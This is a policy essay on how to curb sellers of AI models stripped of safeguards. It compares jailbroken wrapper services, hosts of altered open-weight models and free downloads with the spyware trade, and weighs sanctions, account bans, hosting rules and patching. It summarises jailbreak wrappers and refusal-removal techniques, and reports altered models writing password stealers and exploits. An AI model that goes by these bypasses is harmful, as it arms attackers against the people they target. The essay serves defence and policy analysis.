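| Claim | Wrapper service, such as Kriminal.ai | Company hosting an altered open-weight model, such as Abliteration | Free download of an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can identify the seller | the supplier, yes; the operators, seldom | yes | often only a username |
| The seller depends on a chokepoint | yes, its account with an AI company | partly; it needs servers, but many firms rent them out | no, once people have the file |
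| Pressure there reduces harm | briefly | somewhat, mainly among casual users | very little |
| Buyers cannot easily go elsewhere | false | false | false |

A wrapper service most resembles a spyware vendor because it depends on a supplier that can cut it off, as Kriminal depends on Grok's developer. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Vitaly Simonovich, who examined two WormGPT products for Cato Networks, said the developer could look for the hidden instructions such a service sends with its requests and revoke its access keys. He warned that this could become "a cat-and-mouse game". Revoking keys would not work on the product that ran on Mixtral, because anyone can host that model.

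Abliteration is easier to identify than most of Intellexa's companies were, since it operates openly from Palo Alto. But American law gives officials little to enforce. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Under a framework introduced in August, the largest developers voluntarily give the government new models to check before release, but all open-source models are exempt. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation".

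Wright reports that TechCrunch found Abliteration's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords from the Chrome browser and agreed to a request about cultivating a dangerous pathogen. Abliteration also does not depend on one model developer. It added a version of a DeepSeek model less than eight weeks after launching its version of GLM-5.3.

The argument from spyware fails almost completely for free downloads. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and removing the altered copies would leave the original. When Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, the model's scores on three public tests of refusal fell from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%. According to Wright, Anthropic counted this alteration among the simple techniques available to attackers, which got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and has a commercial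 interest in such findings. If the findings are right, deleting every altered copy would not stop a capable criminal for long, because the criminal could alter Z.ai's official version.

Buyers can go elsewhere in all three cases, which is the largest difference from spyware. Dave Tyson, of the security company Apollo Information Systems, told The Record in 2025 that the dark web had hundreds of uncensored models. A criminal who loses one model can replace it in a few minutes, while a government that loses Pegasus has to buy and install a new system.

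In one respect, though, criminals should be easier to deter than governments. Shires (2024) points out in *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities* that people who hack for money stop when it is no longer profitable, so market measures affect them directly. Governments that spy for national security have other motives, so these measures affect them only indirectly. But a fraudster who expects to steal $10,000 won't give up because a subscription to an unrestricted model has risen from $20 to $200 a month.

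Governments and AI companies get more leverage from the quality of models than from their price, because criminals who want the strongest models still have to get them from companies that run their own servers. That leverage shrinks as open-weight models improve. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that these models were "getting almost as good as frontier models".

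### The sanctions on First VPN

NSO sold expensive systems to governments, so its case is a poor guide to how sanctions would affect someone selling $50 subscriptions to strangers. The US Treasury set a closer precedent on 13 July 2026, when it sanctioned First VPN Service, its administrator Dmytro Rashevskyi, and a Belarusian named Yegeniy Silayev. A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts internet traffic and hides where it comes from. Silayev sold "cryptors", which disguise malicious software as harmless files. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026), ransomware groups that used these services caused billions of dollars in losses.

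First VPN had a lot in common with sellers of unrestricted models. The Treasury acknowledged that VPNs have lawful uses. Since 2014 First VPN had advertised on criminal forums, including Exploit, where Luciferus was also sold. It had promised to keep no logs and to refuse to help the police. It was also cheap. TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions FirstVPN and Ransomware Enablers Behind Attacks on Americans* (2026) traced cryptocurrency payments totaling $715, $120 and $58 from three ransomware groups to First VPN.

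The executive order behind the sanctions covers people who give material support to serious cyberattacks from abroad, including ransomware attacks on Americans or their allies. The Treasury could sanction Rashevskyi without a conviction, and without proving in court that he meant a particular attack to succeed. Sanctions are therefore quicker than the conspiracy charges that prosecutors could bring against a seller of models.

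The Treasury would still need evidence that the seller had helped attackers. First VPN's servers carried attack traffic, so investigators could look for those servers in victims' records. Investigators can seldom tell from a ransomware program which model was used to help write it. The evidence would more likely come from payments, like those TRM traced, or from messages seized from a gang.

Officials would also have to decide what kind of product the model was. The Treasury described cryptors as tools built specifically to make malware stealthier, and it could easily describe a model sold as WormGPT in similar terms. Abliteration is harder to classify. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers zero retention of customers' data by default, which resembles First VPN's promise to keep no logs. But many businesses want suppliers to keep no copies of confidential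 material, and Abliteration markets its service openly to security teams and government contractors. Sanctions are mainly a tool against foreigners, and American authorities have more direct ways to act against Abliteration, which is a Californian company.

It is too early to say whether the sanctions reduced ransomware attacks, and their effect will be hard to separate from that of a police operation two months earlier. In May, European police, with the FBI's support, took down the website and servers of First VPN, which had been advertising to criminals for more than a decade. Europol, the EU's police agency, said it had arrested the administrator, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions First VPN Service, others for abetting ransomware gangs* (2026).

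The sanctions gave other companies a list of things to block. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, published First VPN's cryptocurrency addresses, four web domains, a Telegram channel and a support email address. A seller can replace all of these, but doing so cuts it off from existing customers, who then have to work out whether the new contact details are genuine.

### The chokepoints one by one

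AI companies have the most power over resellers and wrapper services, because every request passes through an account that the company controls. Closing an account takes little effort and works immediately, but a reseller can make its accounts hard to spot by spreading requests across many of them. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for an ordinary busy customer. Anthropic suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), but a reseller could use accounts in the same way.

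To find such patterns, a company has to keep records of what customers ask. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it stored Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and that this policy hurt its dealings with customers. Investigators also lose information when a company closes accounts. The Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is moving to open-weight models, where AI companies can no longer see what attackers are trying to do. Stricter account checks would probably speed up that move.

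Hosting matters most for sellers of altered models, because the largest models need rented servers. AllModels lists several independent companies running the same altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's model, so pressure on one host would achieve little. A rule would have to bind every large hosting company to have much effect.

The US Commerce Department has shown that it can make data centres check who ultimately owns their customers. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's export control office said it wanted to stop buyers from getting round chip restrictions through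 data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

A small seller of unrestricted models would fall outside this rule, because it uses little computing power and may have no Chinese parent company. Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that controls built around huge computing clusters miss models that are small, hidden or openly published. A lower computing threshold would catch more sellers, but hosts would have to examine thousands of lawful customers and perhaps inspect what they were running.

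Payment companies can hinder a seller's business without stopping it. TRM Labs says the five addresses listed for First VPN all appear to be at one exchange, Cryptomus, so one company could have frozen the money in them. But the Treasury also listed 15 addresses for Rashevskyi in eight currencies, and he could have opened others in minutes. Pressure on exchanges probably does more to help investigators after a crime than to prevent one. TRM has an interest in saying so because it sells tracing services, but the public record of cryptocurrency payments does make old transactions easy to check.

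The obvious place to restrict free downloads is the site that hosts the files. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October 2026 it removed an altered GLM-5.3 that its publisher had labelled as for "offensive cyber". It left up other altered models by the same publisher, and several by other people who also advertised them for offensive hacking. The company did not explain the difference.

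The policy is hard to apply consistently, because removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that anyone designed it for attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says the result is simply an "answering machine". Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work the technique is based on, said he felt "a bit torn".

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing finished copies to everyone. He has a good point about casual users, the main people Hugging Face would deter by removing more models. The burden would fall on writers, researchers and others who download altered models for lawful reasons. A rule against models that their publishers advertise for attacks would spare most of those people, though a publisher could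 evade it by changing the label.

Search engines and app stores offer less leverage over sellers. Google could remove Kriminal.ai from its results, but the site would lose only curious visitors, not buyers who come through forums or Telegram. Most of the known sellers work through websites, messaging channels or APIs, so they don't need their own app. Apple and Google could press Telegram to close sellers' channels, but a threat to remove such a widely used app over a handful of channels would hardly be credible.

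Spyware vendors have high research costs, so cutting off their investors is a strong way to constrain them. A model seller can start with a few thousand dollars, so losing investors would hurt only a company that wanted to grow quickly. Investors have more influence over the platforms and developers that sellers rely on, but they disagree about what should happen there. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes it the owner of the main model library. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open-weight models after reports that the Trump administration might ban domestic use of Chinese ones.

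Huang argued that openness makes effective safeguards easier to build, because a broad range of researchers can examine the models. Wright reports that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and free models compete with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

### The Atlantic Council's proposals

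In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, whose researchers mapped the spyware market, published the fullest attempt to apply that market's lessons to AI. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that lists of forbidden firms and countries stay fixed while companies move. It mainly concerns Chinese companies' access to leading American models, so its evidence applies only partly to sellers of models without safeguards.

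OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts what the Defense Department buys, not what American companies sell to the listed firms. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the sales had reopened a debate in the United States about restricting AI models as it does advanced chips.

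The companies have different rules for Chinese customers. OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned firms elsewhere, and told the newspaper that nationality alone should not decide access. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and any foreign businesses they own, according to The Next Web.

The Atlantic Council compares the Singapore sales with QuaDream, which sold Israeli spyware through a subsidiary abroad. The comparison helps explain how a subsidiary changes which rules apply, but it is weaker as evidence of evasion. QuaDream created its reseller partly to get round export controls, while large Chinese companies have many ordinary reasons to own a business in Singapore.

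The other main piece of evidence is the US restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to that model and to Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not readily separate users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that several accounts describe this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

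Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. It said the technique it had seen demonstrated found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

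The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 showed that officials can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in one evening. They can't do that to GLM-5.3. Export controls of this kind therefore fall hardest on companies that keep their models on their own servers and invest in safeguards, and don't affect sellers who remove safeguards. They also create work for others. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality.

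The Atlantic Council draws four proposals from this evidence. The first is to regulate the whole chain, including resellers, subsidiaries and investors, and to make AI resellers and business customers disclose who really owns them. This would help against people who resell access to mainstream models, because they depend on false names, but not against free downloads, which involve no sale.

The Atlantic Council suggests starting with the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which extends some export restrictions from listed companies to their affiliates. But the department suspended the rule in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). Reviving the rule would not by itself stop the Singapore sales, because the Pentagon's list is separate from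 the Commerce Department's.

The Atlantic Council also wants officials to track individuals, because spyware founders and staff turn up at new companies when old ones get into trouble. Tracking company names is not enough, because firms can change them. The Indian hack-for-hire firm Appin, for example, is now called Sunkissed Organic Farms, according to *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (Starks, 2026). In September 2026 three members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to put it and two others on the Entity List, which would limit their access to American software and cloud services. The lawmakers said these groups had been spying on Americans for more than fifteen years.

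Tracking individuals would work for the officers of a registered model company. It might work even better against small sellers than it does in the spyware trade, since a small seller is usually one or two people. But officials would first have to identify an anonymous seller, and others may then take over the name, as happened with WormGPT.

The proposal to screen investment is the least useful here. The Treasury's current rules cover American money going abroad and focus on semiconductors. The Atlantic Council proposes extending them to offensive AI capabilities. That could slow a foreign company trying to build attack tools on a large scale, but it would not affect Abliteration, which is American, or Luciferus, which probably needs no investors.

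Cooperation with allies has the best record. European police working with the FBI seized First VPN's servers, and Britain announced sanctions on other cybercriminals on the same day as the US Treasury. Allied governments can do the same to a forum seller whose servers are in their territory. They have much less influence over the supply of models, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese and have already published theirs.

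### Sparing researchers and defenders

Many people who want a model without refusals are defending computers, and the 2015 attempt to write spyware controls into American law failed largely because the wording would have covered defenders too. Shires proposes asking whether an intrusion is "permissioned", which is simpler than asking whether a use is legitimate. An intrusion is permissioned if the user, owner and operator of the system have all agreed to it, and "unpermissioned" if at least one of them has not. Testers hired by a bank to break into its network have permission, but a government that infects a journalist's phone does not, even if a judge approved it.

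Before letting an unrestricted model attack a live network, the company hosting it could ask the customer for a signed authorisation that names the systems, or for proof of control over them. This would take honest testers some time, but they normally have such authorisation from their clients already. The check would also give a court concrete evidence to examine if the customer turned out to be a criminal.

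Asking who owns the machine does not work as well for finding flaws, because it does not help a seller tell a researcher from an attacker. Both can look for a browser flaw on their own laptops, and the attacker commits a crime only when he uses the flaw on somebody else. Shires also warns that people in the supply chain often claim not to know how customers use their products and rarely have a reason to find out.

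Registered companies would obey such a rule and Luciferus would not, so a strict rule could push some of Abliteration's customers to worse sellers. But it would leave criminals with fewer convenient options. Buyers on anonymous forums risk paying for nothing, as the Indiana University researchers did three times. A rule is therefore worth having if it hinders criminals more than defenders, which is more likely for a rule about selling hosted access than for a ban on publishing altered models.

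### Fixing the flaws first

Software fixes, the measure with the best record against spyware, don't require anyone to identify a seller. They also work on attacks that a free model helped to write. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reports. An attacker can simply try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

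1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails once on a hard flaw will often fail again. But these were known flaws, so anyone with the latest browser would have been safe from all of them.

The difficulty is speed, because AI has helped to cut the time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in attacks from weeks to days or hours, according to the Paris Peace Forum. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Wright reports that some owners took their sites offline while they installed the fix. Apple can send an update to every iPhone, but thousands of website owners have to install fixes themselves, and some take months. Help for slow owners, such as automatic updates or public money for hospitals and town councils, would protect people whichever model an attacker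 used.

Software fixes do much less to prevent fraud. Interpol, the international police organisation, told the Forum that AI's most visible effects on crime include online scams, phishing, identity theft and sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. Most of these crimes deceive or frighten a person rather than exploit a flaw in software. Banks can stop some of them by delaying suspicious transfers, and companies can stop some by confirming payment requests by telephone, without knowing whether a model wrote the message.
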